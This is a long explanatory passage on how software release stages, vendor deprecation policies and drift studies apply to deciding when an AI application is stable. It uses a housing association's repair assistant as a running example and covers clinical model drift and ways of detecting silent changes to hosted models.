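| A version of an API | No notice | 9 months or 3 releases | Never within the same major version |
| A command for users | No notice | 3 months or 1 release | 12 months or 2 releases |
| A command for administrators | No notice | 3 months or 1 release | 6 months or 1 release |

The project also may not retire a stable API in favour of one that is still in beta.

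A beta can last too long. By 2019, some Kubernetes APIs had been in beta for years. Kubernetes' *KEP-1635* (2019) explains that companies had built important infrastructure on them, and that developers had less reason to finish an API that everyone was already using. The project therefore gave each beta API nine months to become stable or be replaced by a new beta version, after which it would start to be phased out. As an early result, TechTarget's *Kubernetes security project faces reckoning over beta status* reported that contributors had agreed to deprecate Pod Security Policy, a security control in beta since 2016, and start work on a replacement.

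A team can still stay in beta by releasing a new version every nine months, but its users will have to adapt to each one and will complain. Kubernetes later turned new beta APIs off by default, so fewer people come to depend on them by accident. An AI pilot could also have a time limit and be off by default. The US rules for federal pilots require a limited duration but don't specify how long. If a pilot switches off automatically after nine months, somebody has to decide whether to continue it.

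### Debian: wait, compare, then freeze

Debian is a volunteer project that assembles an operating system from tens of thousands of software packages. A new version of a package first enters a collection called *unstable*. If it meets certain conditions, it moves to *testing*. Roughly every two years, *testing* becomes the next *stable* release.

Under Debian's release policy, an update normally waits in unstable for ten days if its urgency is low, five if medium and two if high. Urgent updates wait least because delay can also do harm. The package must also work on all the types of processor that the current version supports, and Debian Wiki's *Debian Testing* adds that it must not make more packages in the collection impossible to install. It must not introduce new release-critical bugs, which are faults serious enough to keep a package out of a release, or cause automated tests to fail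 where they passed before. Faults already in the current version don't block the update, so an imperfect package can still improve. This is a non-inferiority rule with a margin of zero for serious bugs.

Waiting ten days proves little if nobody installs the package in that time. Debian relies on having enough users of unstable to find serious faults quickly. An AI pilot defined only by its length has the same weakness, since users may ask 5,000 questions in three months or only 50.

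Before a release, Debian allows fewer and fewer changes. The freeze for Debian 13 (trixie) began on 15 March 2025, when the release team ruled out large or disruptive changes. From 15 April the team wanted only small, targeted fixes, every update waited at least ten days, and packages not already in testing could no longer enter. From 15 May the team reviewed each change to the most important packages and to packages without automated tests, while other updates waited 20 days. From 27 July it reviewed every change, and the release followed on 9 August. Late changes need the strongest justification because they get the least testing before users depend on them. The housing association could likewise stop changing its prompt for the last weeks of the trial, because otherwise most of its evidence will be about versions it no longer uses.

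The Debian Wiki explains that the software in a released version of Debian does not change, apart from security fixes. Debian gives version 13 three years of full support, until August 2028, and two more of long-term support on fewer types of processor. Here "stable" does mean unchanging, because administrators have built other programs around the system, and sometimes around its faults, and would rather keep a known fault than have to investigate an improvement.

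In May 2026, Gevers (2026) announced in *bits from the release team* that Debian would keep new packages out of testing unless they are reproducible, meaning that anyone who builds the package from the same source code gets an identical file. Gevers later added that maintainers can ask for exceptions. A language model, by contrast, can give different answers to the same question, partly because it picks its words with some randomness. Customers could once reduce this by lowering a setting called temperature. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists temperature among the settings that the company removed from its interface in the version of 21 October 2026, and recommends guiding the model through the prompt instead. A tester therefore has to ask the same question several times to learn how the model handles it.

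### Version numbers, canaries and error budgets

Many developers follow *semantic versioning*, in which each release has three numbers, such as 2.4.1. They raise the last number for a bug fix, the middle one for a new feature that doesn't affect existing uses, and the first for a change that can break programs written for the old version. Versions that begin with 0 are in initial development, and anything may change. The scheme requires a written description of the public interface, because without one nobody can tell whether a change breaks it.

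AI vendors' model numbers don't follow semantic versioning. A program that set its own sampling temperature could use Claude Opus 4.6 but gets an error from Claude Opus 4.7, a change that would have required a new first number under semantic versioning. The programmer can at least see that error. If a new model starts to classify "no hot water" as routine instead of urgent, its replies keep the same format and every program that reads them keeps running. Semantic versioning wouldn't require a new first number for that change, because the interface is the same.

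A *canary release* tests behaviour more directly. Developers send a small share of traffic to the new version, compare its failures with those of the old one, and then expand the share or return to the old version. This limits the harm a bad version can do and quickly exposes common failures, but it is a poor way to find rare ones. Suppose the association tries a new prompt on 100 questions, and the prompt gives a wrong answer 1 time in 100, twice the tolerated rate. The chance that all 100 answers will be right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 per cent. The method also works best when failures are easy to see. A crashed program leaves a record, but somebody has to check an answer about a boiler to find out that it is wrong.

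An *error budget* is the amount of failure that a team's reliability target allows. A service that should work 99.9 per cent of the time may be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. While some of the budget remains, the developers may take risks with new features. Once they have used it up, they release only repairs until the service is back within its target.

The housing association tolerates one wrong answer in 200. If tenants ask 6,000 questions a year, the budget is

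6,000 × 1/200 = 30 wrong answers.

Suppose the assistant makes 21 mistakes on 2,000 questions in the first four months. It has used 70 per cent of the budget in a third of the year, and at that rate the remaining nine allowed mistakes will last about seven more weeks. The association can stop all changes except repairs and have officers read more of the answers. It agreed to do this before anyone knew the result, so it doesn't have to argue about whether 21 is a lot.

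That calculation assumes somebody finds every mistake. If officers check one answer in twenty, they see 300 a year. An assistant that exactly meets its limit will make 1.5 mistakes in 300 answers on average, but in about one year in five it will make three or more, and so appear to be making mistakes at twice the permitted rate or higher. The stricter limit for gas leaks needs its own budget, because otherwise an answer that tells a tenant to ignore a smell of gas would count no more than one that misjudges a dripping tap.

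### What AI vendors commit to

AI vendors have borrowed these labels from software. Their terms are mostly about how long a customer can keep using a model.

Google uses four labels for its Gemini models. It releases *experimental* models to gather feedback, considers them generally unsuitable for production, and may change their availability. Customers may use a *preview* in production, but Google can deprecate it with two weeks' notice. *Latest* is an alias that Google moves to each new release, which may be experimental, after giving two weeks' notice by email. Google says *stable* models "usually don't change". Google shut down Gemini 3 Pro while it was still a preview and gave its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, the same label. Kubernetes would allow this too, since one beta replaced another. According to its release notes, Google will shut down a May preview of its Antigravity agent on 5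 October 2026.

Google Cloud defines a stable model as one it makes available and supports for production use. It announces a model's retirement date once the next stable version is out, and blocks new access one month before that date. It promised to keep Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in June 2025, available until at least 16 October 2026.

OpenAI's *Deprecations* sets minimum notice periods of six months for generally available models and three months for specialised variants, such as those for coding. Previews may get as little as two weeks' notice. OpenAI can shorten any of these periods for safety or legal compliance. It scheduled the snapshot gpt-5-2025-08-07 for removal from the API on 11 December 2026, exactly six months after giving notice and sixteen months after the date in the snapshot's name. In October 2025, OpenAI retired an alias called text-moderation-stable. It also scheduled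 the closure of its Evals platform, which customers used to test their applications, for 30 November 2026. An operator should keep its own copy of its test cases, because the vendor may retire the testing tool as well as the model.

Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. It told customers on 30 September 2026 that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5, and withdrew it on 30 November. It also publishes a date for each active model before which it doesn't expect to retire it. For its newest models, that date is a year after release. In its advice to people who miss an old model's manner, Anthropic says it has historically deprecated most models after about a year.

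Microsoft, whose Foundry service hosts models from many developers, makes the most specific commitment about the model itself. It states that for a generally available model "weights and APIs are fixed", and that security patches to the surrounding software don't affect outputs. It normally sets the retirement date at 18 months from launch, closes the model to new customers after 12, and grants no extensions. The weights of a preview model may change, and Microsoft moves customers to a replacement with 30 days' notice, whether they want it or not.

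| Vendor | Notice before a preview goes | Notice before a stable or generally available model goes |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 2 weeks | Date announced after the next stable version appears |
| OpenAI | As little as 2 weeks | 6 months, or 3 for specialised variants |
| Anthropic | 60 days if publicly released | 60 days |
| Microsoft | 30 days | 60 days, with the date normally set at launch |

None of these vendors commits to a rate of correct answers on any task. Microsoft comes closest to promising consistent behaviour by committing to fixed weights, which rules out one major cause of change, though customers have to take this on trust. Microsoft doesn't say whether the commitment covers the content filter it applies by default. Kubernetes goes further by forbidding developers to significantly change what any part of an API does within a version, even an alpha version. It can make that commitment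 because its developers have written down what each part is supposed to do.

An operator can't safely promise its own users more than its vendor promises it. If the association needed four months to gather evidence on its assistant, a vendor's 60 days' notice won't be enough to repeat that work for a new model. The association should start testing a likely successor as soon as one appears. It can't always know which one to test, because Microsoft names the official replacement only 90 to 120 days before retirement, in case a better model comes along.

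The association also has to decide what happens if it misses the deadline. On Microsoft's standard deployments, a customer can let the service move to the replacement automatically or have it stop. When two versions of GPT-4o retired in March 2026, Microsoft upgraded standard deployments to GPT-5.1. The automatic upgrade is probably the better choice for a shop's chatbot. But if an assistant sends tenants answers that no officer has read, stopping is safer, as long as officers can take over. An automatic upgrade would give tenants answers from a model that nobody has tested on repairs.

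### One company's criteria for AI features

The vendors' labels don't cover performance in a particular use, so someone closer to that use has to set the criteria. GitLab, which sells a platform for writing and testing software, builds AI features on other companies' models. Its staff handbook has a table for moving these features from experiment to beta to general availability. McCaslin added the last row in *Document AI Feature Model Output Quality Validation*.

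| Criterion | Experiment | Beta | General availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence that users have the problem | Assumptions are enough | Some evidence, some assumptions | Evidence only, or no high-risk assumptions |
| Tests of the solution | Not required | 6 internal users | 6 external users |
| Success in use | No data yet | Team reaches its own quality goals | Team reaches its own quality goals |
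| Quality of AI output and usability | Not required | Team reaches its own quality goals | Team reaches its own quality goals |

The weakness is that half the table has the same entry for beta and general availability, and the team that built the feature sets the goals. Six users are enough to show that a button is confusing but too few to establish an error rate.

McCaslin's guidance on risk is stricter. Teams rate how much harm a feature could do and how confident they are in its output; high confidence requires strong evidence from at least two customer-facing sources. A high-risk feature with high confidence needs at least 500 test cases aimed at the identified risks, a daily automated run, several sessions with at least ten external users each, and explicit approval from leadership. If confidence is low, a high-risk feature should stay experimental and off by default unless leadership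 approves going further. If a team can't judge either the risk or its confidence, it should not release the feature.

GitLab's *Support for features in different stages of development* adds a test that applies to any kind of software. The team imagines that it has already promoted the feature and that a known risk then occurs. If the company would declare an incident and rush out a fix, the feature isn't ready. At the housing association, managers would shut the assistant down within the hour if an answer that no staff member had read told a tenant who smells gas to wait until Monday. They should not promote the assistant while they think such an answer is reasonably likely. The test only works for risks that somebody has thought of.

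### Can an AI feature ever leave beta?

There is an argument that it can't. In ordinary software, a beta ends when the developers have fixed the important bugs, which are departures from what the program should do. But nobody can write down what an assistant that answers free-form questions should do in every case, because the possible questions are endless and two experienced officers may disagree about the right answer to some of them. Without a complete specification, the developers can't list all the bugs, so there is no point at which they have dealt with them. Repairs are also less reliable. A programmer who corrects a tax rate in a payroll program can usually trace what else depends on it, but a new sentence in a prompt may affect any answer.

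As it stands, the argument would also rule out calling most ordinary software stable, because hardly any of it has a complete specification either. Debian releases packages with known bugs as long as none is release-critical. The Kubernetes criterion for general availability concerns only the problems that people found during beta.

A specification can set limits on rates and ranges without listing every correct answer. A manufacturer that sells a 100-ohm resistor with a 5 per cent tolerance doesn't state the exact resistance of each one, yet engineers build reliable circuits from them. The association's limit of one wrong answer in 200 works the same way. The association can also add absolute rules, such as giving the emergency number in every reply to a message about gas, and enforce some of them with ordinary code outside the model. An earlier version of GitLab's handbook page, which survives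 in Denomas' *UX maturity requirements for AI-assisted features*, gave 50 per cent accuracy for beta and 90 per cent for general availability as an example. GitLab's *Rollout plan AI builder Beta release* sets an actual limit for a feature that writes configuration files, which contain the instructions a computer follows to build and test a program. Before the feature could move from experiment to beta, at least 95 per cent of the files had to be valid and runnable, with no serious incidents for two weeks.

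GitLab's example also shows a difficulty with the reply. A computer can check whether a file runs, but a file that runs can still test the wrong program. The failures that matter most are often harder to count. Counting them requires human judges, and their disagreement limits how strict a standard anyone can verify. If two repairs officers put 3 per cent of cases in different classes of urgency, the association can't tell from one officer's verdicts whether the assistant is wrong 0.5 per cent of the time. It would first have to settle the disputed cases, perhaps with a panel, or exclude them and say so. For a task such as advising a tenant on a quarrel with a neighbour, the judges may never agree closely enough.

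A failure rate also applies only to the mix of questions it was measured on, and that mix can change because people search for weaknesses in a chatbot. If one tenant finds a phrase that makes the assistant promise compensation and posts it online, a failure that occurred once in 10,000 questions during the trial may occur fifty times in a day. The measured rate was correct for the trial but is no use for predicting failures on that day. It is also impossible to set a limit in advance for a kind of failure that nobody has imagined.

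The permanent-beta argument fails for narrow tasks whose answers people can check, but it is much stronger for an assistant meant to help with anything. Many applications include both. Kubernetes gives each feature its own stage, and the association could do the same. It could label the sorting of repairs stable and send those answers out without review, while keeping free-form advice in beta, with an officer reading each reply and an expiry date for the beta.

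## Checking whether results last in use and carry over to new settings

Even if the housing association has labelled repair sorting stable, pinned the model snapshot and stopped editing the prompt, the assistant's results may get worse because tenants, homes and office routines keep changing. The association may also want to use the assistant in a district where nobody has tried it. In both cases, it has to judge how much of its old evidence still applies. Much of the research on this comes from medicine, where hospitals record what happened to patients after a program made its prediction.

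### Time, population and working practice

Drift in *population* is a change in the people or cases an application deals with. If the association takes over a block of sheltered flats, the assistant will get more questions from elderly tenants, who may describe faults differently. Drift in *working practice* is a change in how people produce the data the application depends on. If staff start to log finished repairs on Fridays instead of the same day, the assistant will treat completed jobs as open until Friday. Drift in *time* is any decline that neither of these explains.

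The causes often overlap. *Emerging algorithmic bias* (Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) describes a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In the first months of the coronavirus pandemic, the model's alerts rose by 43 per cent, and staff temporarily switched it off. The causes are still worth separating because their remedies differ. Retraining may help with new kinds of patients, but if nurses have begun to fill in a form later in the day, changing the form may be easier.

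### Four hospital systems that nobody altered

In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four AI systems at a large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months after they entered service. Nobody changed the models, their inputs, alert thresholds or intended use in that time. System A predicted which inpatients would need intensive care within 24 hours. System B predicted sepsis, System C supported diagnosis in outpatient clinics, and System D used CT and MR scans to predict a bad outcome within 30 days. All four had met their acceptance criteria before deployment.

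One of the main measures was *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who goes on to have the event than to a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Only the order of the scores matters, so halving every predicted risk would not change the AUROC.

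Calibration concerns the size of the predicted risks. To measure it, statisticians fit the line

log odds of the event = intercept + slope × predicted log odds,

where the odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p). A well-calibrated model has an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too spread out, with too large a gap between the high risks and the low ones.

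| System | AUROC: before deployment, first 6 months, later | Calibration slope: before deployment, first 6 months, later |
|---|---|---|
| A (intensive care) | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 |
| B (sepsis) | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 |
| C (diagnosis) | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 |
| D (scans) | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 |

System A's calibration was already getting worse in the first six months, but a team that tracked only its AUROC would have seen almost no change. Tracking only calibration isn't enough either, because System D's calibration slope held up best of the four systems while its AUROC fell the most.

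### How a sound ranking can hide a wrong risk

Suppose a ward team reviews every patient whose predicted risk is at least 10 per cent. System A's later intercept was −0.36. If that figure and the slope of 0.71 describe a single line, then a patient with a predicted risk of 8 per cent, whose predicted log odds are ln(0.08/0.92) = −2.44, has actual log odds of

−0.36 + 0.71 × (−2.44) = −2.09,

or a risk of about 11 per cent. This patient should get a review but won't, and the same is true of everyone whose predicted risk lies between about 7 and 10 per cent. At the other end of the scale, a predicted 60 per cent is really about 48 per cent. But the line keeps all the patients in the same order, so these errors don't lower the AUROC at all.

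Kopanitsa doesn't say whether the intercept comes from the same fit as the slope. If it comes from a separate fit, the negative value means the model overstated risks on average, and the ward would have had too many alerts instead. AUROC would not have shown that either.

The harm this does depends on how people use the score. *Validation, Calibration and Transparency, More than Accuracy*, an appraisal of AI for tackling drug-resistant infections, notes that a poorly calibrated model can still rank patients for review. It can also work at a fixed cut-off if someone has measured its error rates there on outside data. But it can't support a rule that takes a predicted 30 per cent literally. The housing association would depend on calibration if it let the assistant send answers unread whenever the assistant reported at least 99 per cent confidence.

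### Missing and late data

Kopanitsa also compared the decline in calibration with changes in the patients and in the data. On a standardised scale where 0 means no association, missing inputs scored from −0.21 in System D to −0.42 in System A. Late data was clearly associated with the decline in every system except C. Changes in patient demographics scored between −0.03 and −0.06, too close to zero to distinguish from chance. In Systems A and B, the missing inputs were mostly recent vital signs, laboratory results still pending when the model ran, and forms staff had not yet completed. The patients had changed little, but the model had less information about them when it made its prediction.

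This is an observational study of four systems in one organisation. The monthly data give only about two dozen observations per system, and missing data, delays and miscalibration all grew over the same period. The pooled analysis allows for the passage of time, but the effects of factors that rise together are hard to separate. The study therefore doesn't establish that a better data feed would have restored the calibration. It also excluded systems that their operators often retrained or adjusted, so it provides no evidence about well-maintained systems.

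The slope can also fall when staff act on a correct prediction. If a ward team responds to a high score and prevents the patient from getting worse, the prediction will look too high afterwards. Kopanitsa acknowledges this feedback but did not model it.

Counting missing data doesn't always reveal that a model is getting worse. *From Network Experience to Subscriber Retention* (2026) describes a model that predicts which customers will leave a mobile phone company. It met its targets for up to five months, but before that period ended, a much larger share of the customers it flagged turned out to be staying. Neither the measure of change in the inputs nor the share of missing values explained why. An operator should count missing and late inputs because it can do so immediately and with little effort, but it still has to check outcomes.

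### How common is ageing?

In an earlier study, *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) trained four standard types of model on 32 datasets about weather, flight delays, hospital waiting times and share prices. They simulated deployment at random dates and measured how the error grew as the model aged. Quality declined in 91 per cent of the 128 combinations of model and dataset, even though the researchers had picked data without abrupt changes. One neural network predicted accurately for a year and then deteriorated sharply, while a simpler model stayed accurate on the same data. The 91 per cent includes mild declines as well as severe ones, and each model had learned from only one year of data.

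A later paper, *Drift Happens* (2026), also found that performance fell as the gap between training and use widened. It tested models ranging from simple baselines to pretrained transformers, the family that includes language models. The size of the loss varies widely between studies. In *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026), models of suicide risk trained on pooled past data lost an average of 5.1 per cent of their AUROC over two years and 12.1 per cent over eight, compared with models trained in the current year. A training method designed to withstand drift roughly halved the two-year loss. *Prospective validation and real-time implementation* reports only a modest fall for a model that predicts death after surgery, although the patients it was used on differed from those in its training data.

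Kopanitsa's Systems A and B lost calibration but still ranked cases well, and the same pattern appears outside hospitals. *Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance* froze a model of severe tooth loss in 2016 and applied it to later rounds of the same American health survey. By 2024 its AUROC had fallen only from 0.864 to 0.850, but there were 21 per cent fewer cases than it predicted. On a different national survey the AUROC was just as good, at 0.868, but there were 35 per cent more cases than predicted. No single correction could have fixed both errors, because they ran in opposite directions.

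### When results drift apart between groups

An average can also stay within its limit while one group receives much worse service. Davis and colleagues studied this using records of 1.74 million operations at US veterans' hospitals from 2013 to 2023. They trained models on the 2013 cases to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery, and tested them on each later quarter. The tests used stored records, so no surgeon acted on the predictions.

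The gap in accuracy between women and men widened in all three models. In the pneumonia model, accuracy fell for both Black and White patients, but faster for Black patients. The researchers also kept a second set of models that they recalibrated whenever calibration in the whole population worsened. Recalibration returned the gap between women and men to near its original size in the readmission model, narrowed it in the mortality model and did not change it in the pneumonia model. It improved the pneumonia model's accuracy for both Black and White patients but did not close the gap between them.

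A gap between groups can shrink because a model gets worse for one of them. In the original pneumonia model, calibration became more equal between the sexes because it worsened for men and stayed the same for women. Updating the model restored the men's calibration and so kept the gap open. About nine in ten of the patients were men, and a procedure that aims to improve the average will mostly respond to the larger group. Which group a model appears to serve better also depends on the measure. In 2013 the readmission and pneumonia models were more accurate overall for women than for men, but they identified a smaller share of the women who had these complications than of the men who did.

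The housing association could have the same problem without noticing. Suppose 300 of its 6,000 questions a year come from tenants who write English as a second language. The assistant gets 12 of those wrong, or 4 per cent, and 17 of the other 5,700. The total of 29 mistakes is within the yearly budget of 30, but the smaller group's failure rate is eight times the limit. The association would have to set a separate limit for that group and check more of that group's questions, since a random sample of one in twenty would include only about 15 of them a year.

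### A sepsis model in other people's hospitals

Hundreds of American hospitals adopted a sepsis model from Epic Systems, a large supplier of health record software. In 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. The model's AUROC was 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. It missed 67 per cent of sepsis cases while raising alerts in 18 per cent of all stays.

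Fosset and colleagues cite this model as an example of drift, but the Michigan study covered less than a year and had no earlier results from the same hospital for comparison. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* gives a different explanation. Epic had identified sepsis cases from billing codes and dated the onset from when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the official ones and ignored alerts that came after a clinician had already acted. Much of the model's apparent skill had come from recognising patients whom doctors were already treating. Epic's figure was correct for its own definition of the outcome, but hospitals wanted earlier warning. AUROCs elsewhere ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

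Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can tune on data from their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems, all of which had tuned it first. The new version beat the old one at every site, with AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.92.

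The alert threshold did not carry over from one hospital to another. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100. To catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan would need to alert at a score of 14, and Emory Healthcare in Georgia at 37. If Michigan used Emory's threshold, it would miss many more cases. At these thresholds, 13 per cent of flagged patients in Michigan had sepsis, compared with 25 per cent at Emory, so Michigan's staff would have to check about twice as many flagged patients to find each case.

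Hospitals' working practices affected which patients the model could help. In the first hour of a visit, the model can't give a reliable score without a blood count, and some hospitals get one faster than others. For this reason, Wong and colleagues had to leave out 30 per cent of sepsis cases at Michigan but only 10 per cent at Emory. They collected the data straight after the model went live, and for only two months at Emory, so their results are better evidence of differences between hospitals than of how well the model's performance lasts.

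### An eye-screening system meets a dark room

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina, caused by diabetes, that can eventually lead to blindness. Google built a system that detects it in photographs of the eye and tried it in Thailand. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics there. They found that the system needed better images than the clinics could easily produce. Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests* reported that nurses often worked quickly in poor light, and that the system rejected more than a fifth of their photographs. Clinics then told those patients to come back. Because connections were slow, each image took 60 to 90 seconds to upload.

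The system could still read a good photograph accurately. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports on 7,651 patients screened at nine Thai primary care sites. The system caught 91.4 per cent of the sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8 per cent for retina specialists who read the same images. Both correctly identified about 95 per cent of the patients without sight-threatening disease.

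Accuracy also held up at a much larger scale. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) evaluates a system after about 600,000 screenings, using 4,537 images taken at 45 sites over four and a half years. Among readable images, the system rated 97.0 per cent of severe cases as severe and the rest as moderate, which was enough for a referral. But it classed 20.9 per cent of all images as unreadable, compared with 13.1 per cent for human graders. For patients over 60, the system's figure was 32.5 per cent. The sample included only images on which three graders could agree, which probably left out some of the hardest.

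The evidence about reading clear photographs therefore carried over from the laboratory to Thailand and India, but the evidence about how many patients would get an answer during their visit did not. The Indian clinics referred patients with unreadable images to a specialist, which is safe but creates work that the screening was meant to save. Accuracy figures usually exclude unreadable images. *From validation to public health impact* cites a pooled sensitivity of 94 per cent from 34 real-world studies, but only for gradable images. Richer countries have this problem too. The Hospitalist reported that photographs from nine American primary care sites were three times as likely to be unusable as those from two eye clinics.

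### Wide release and new cities

In May 2024, Google began showing AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above ordinary search results for users across the United States. It had already tested such summaries for about a year, mostly with people who signed up to try them. Within days of the launch, users were sharing absurd examples. One summary suggested adding glue to pizza sauce, based on an old joke in an online forum, and another recommended eating a small rock every day, based on a satirical article.

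Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, said that practically nobody had asked how many rocks to eat before the screenshots spread, so there was little serious material on the question. Google responded by limiting the use of satire and forum posts and showing fewer summaries for nonsensical questions. Reid also reported that summaries broke Google's content policies on fewer than one in seven million distinct queries, but a summary can be wrong without breaking a content policy. The trial results may well have held for everyday searches, but they could not cover questions that people asked only because the feature had become famous for its mistakes.

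An AI application can perform worse in use than in testing, even when its users are sincere. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that chatbots identified medical problems with 95 per cent accuracy in the laboratory, but volunteers who had to describe the problem themselves got worse results from the chatbots than from a Google search. Developers' test questions usually contain the relevant facts, whereas a tenant with a headache may not mention a new boiler that could be leaking carbon monoxide.

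Driverless taxis move into new settings more gradually. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and later expanded to San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. In a new city, it typically starts with a trained specialist behind the wheel, then carries its own employees without a driver, and then opens to the public. Millions of miles in Phoenix are good evidence that the cars can detect pedestrians and keep a safe distance elsewhere, but poor evidence of how they handle snow, steep streets in fog or unfamiliar road layouts. Human crash rates also differ between cities, so a claim that the cars are safer than human drivers needs a comparison with drivers in the same city.

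In the autumn of 2025, Austin's school district reported that Waymo cars had illegally passed stopped school buses at least 19 times. Five of these incidents happened after Waymo had updated its software to correct the fault, and in December the company announced a recall to fix it. Drivers must also stop for school buses in Phoenix, so the rule was not new to the cars. But Austin's buses had cameras that recorded passing vehicles, and the same fault may have gone uncounted in other cities. An operator that finds failures in a new setting should therefore check whether they also occur in the old one.

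### How long to watch, and what to write down

Research has not yet established a standard observation period. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) found only 18 studies of how clinical AI performs after development, and only some of those followed systems in live use. *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models* found few studies that tracked a model for more than a year, though models commonly seemed to lose calibration over one to three years. A six-month trial would have missed most of System A's fall in AUROC, and even a one-year trial would have missed the failure of a neural network that Vela and colleagues saw perform well in its first year. Systems therefore need later checks, however long the trial.

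A reasonable minimum observation period is one full cycle of whatever the operator already knows will vary. For repairs, that includes a winter. But a vendor may retire a model after 12 to 18 months, so a full year of observation would use up most of its life. The association can shorten the wait by running the assistant on last winter's stored questions. This would test it on frozen pipes, but not on how staff and tenants behave during a cold week when the phone lines are busy. Until the assistant has been through a winter in live use, the association could have officers keep reading its answers about frozen pipes and label the rest of its sorting stable.

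The description of the context of use should also cover more than the task and the users. The housing association might add four conditions, again with invented figures: the tenants live in the northern district; job records are no more than one day old and available for at least 98 questions in 100; officers read the answers about frozen pipes; and no more than one question in ten goes to an officer because the assistant can't classify it. If the association wants to include the southern district, it can first run the assistant silently there for a few weeks to check whether the questions, records and failure rate are similar. If staff start to log finished repairs only on Fridays, the evidence no longer covers how the association uses the assistant, even though the assistant itself hasn't changed.

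## Checking for changes by the model provider and from fine-tuning

The housing association can ask its staff whether they have started to log repairs later in the week, but it may not hear about changes to the model, because the provider runs it and may not announce them. The association might also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, such as past letters to tenants. In both cases, the association has to judge whether the assistant still behaves as it did when the evidence was gathered, mostly by looking at its answers.

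### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

The best-known early measurement is in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same tasks, including maths problems, opinion surveys, programming and medical licence questions. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84 per cent in March to 51 per cent in June, while GPT-3.5 improved at the same task. GPT-4's accuracy fell partly because the June version responded less to prompts asking it to reason step by step.

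Many readers concluded that GPT-4 had become less capable. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, objected that the study had measured behaviour (what a model does with a particular prompt) rather than capability (what it can do with a suitable one). In the paper's first version, all the numbers in the prime test were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored perfectly and one that always answered "composite" would have scored zero, even if neither could do the arithmetic. Similarly, the programming test counted the June version's code as a failure because the model had put formatting marks around it, and the code wouldn't run with the marks in place.

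The objection is sound, but it doesn't help an operator much, because applications depend on behaviour. If a company's software directly runs code that the model writes, the extra marks will stop the software working. The company can probably fix this by rewording its prompt, once it has noticed the problem. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) also points out that the study compared two openly different versions. It therefore couldn't show whether a model changes while its name and version stay the same.

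### One letter, every hour

Chauvin and colleagues looked for such changes with a very cheap test. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and picks one, partly at random. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest probabilities along with the chosen token. These *log probabilities* contain much more information than the token alone. If the probability that a model begins its reply with "Hello" fell from 60 to 40 per cent, a customer who saw only the replies would need about a hundred from before the change and a hundred from after to detect it reliably.

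The log probabilities themselves fluctuate a little, because servers process requests in batches and on different machines. The test therefore compares averages. A script sends the single letter "x", asks for one token in reply, and records the log probabilities of the top 5 to 20 tokens. After repeating this in two periods, it calculates

S = the average, over all n tokens, of |mean log probability before − mean log probability after|.

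The script checks whether S is larger than chance would produce by mixing the readings from both periods, splitting them at random into two groups and recalculating S, many times. If almost none of the random splits give a value as large as the original S, the model's output has probably changed.

One letter is enough because most changes to a model affect weights throughout it, and so detectably change its response to almost any prompt. Chauvin and colleagues tried the method on 290 altered copies of five small open models. It distinguished altered from unaltered copies with an AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.88 for a set of algebra questions and 0.67 for a statistical comparison of longer replies. It could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning, but was weaker at detecting LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks for a year would cost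 14 cents with this method and 332 dollars with the algebra questions.

They then checked 189 endpoints, each of which is one model as served by one company, every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights so that other companies can host them. Most of the endpoints served open-weight models, but these models also had a higher rate of suspected changes. The companies hosting them had 34 in 31.5 endpoint-years, or slightly more than one per endpoint per year. OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure had three in 11.3 endpoint-years, or about one per endpoint every four years, and none were on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Customers who choose an open-weight model because anyone can inspect it may still find that the host changes it.

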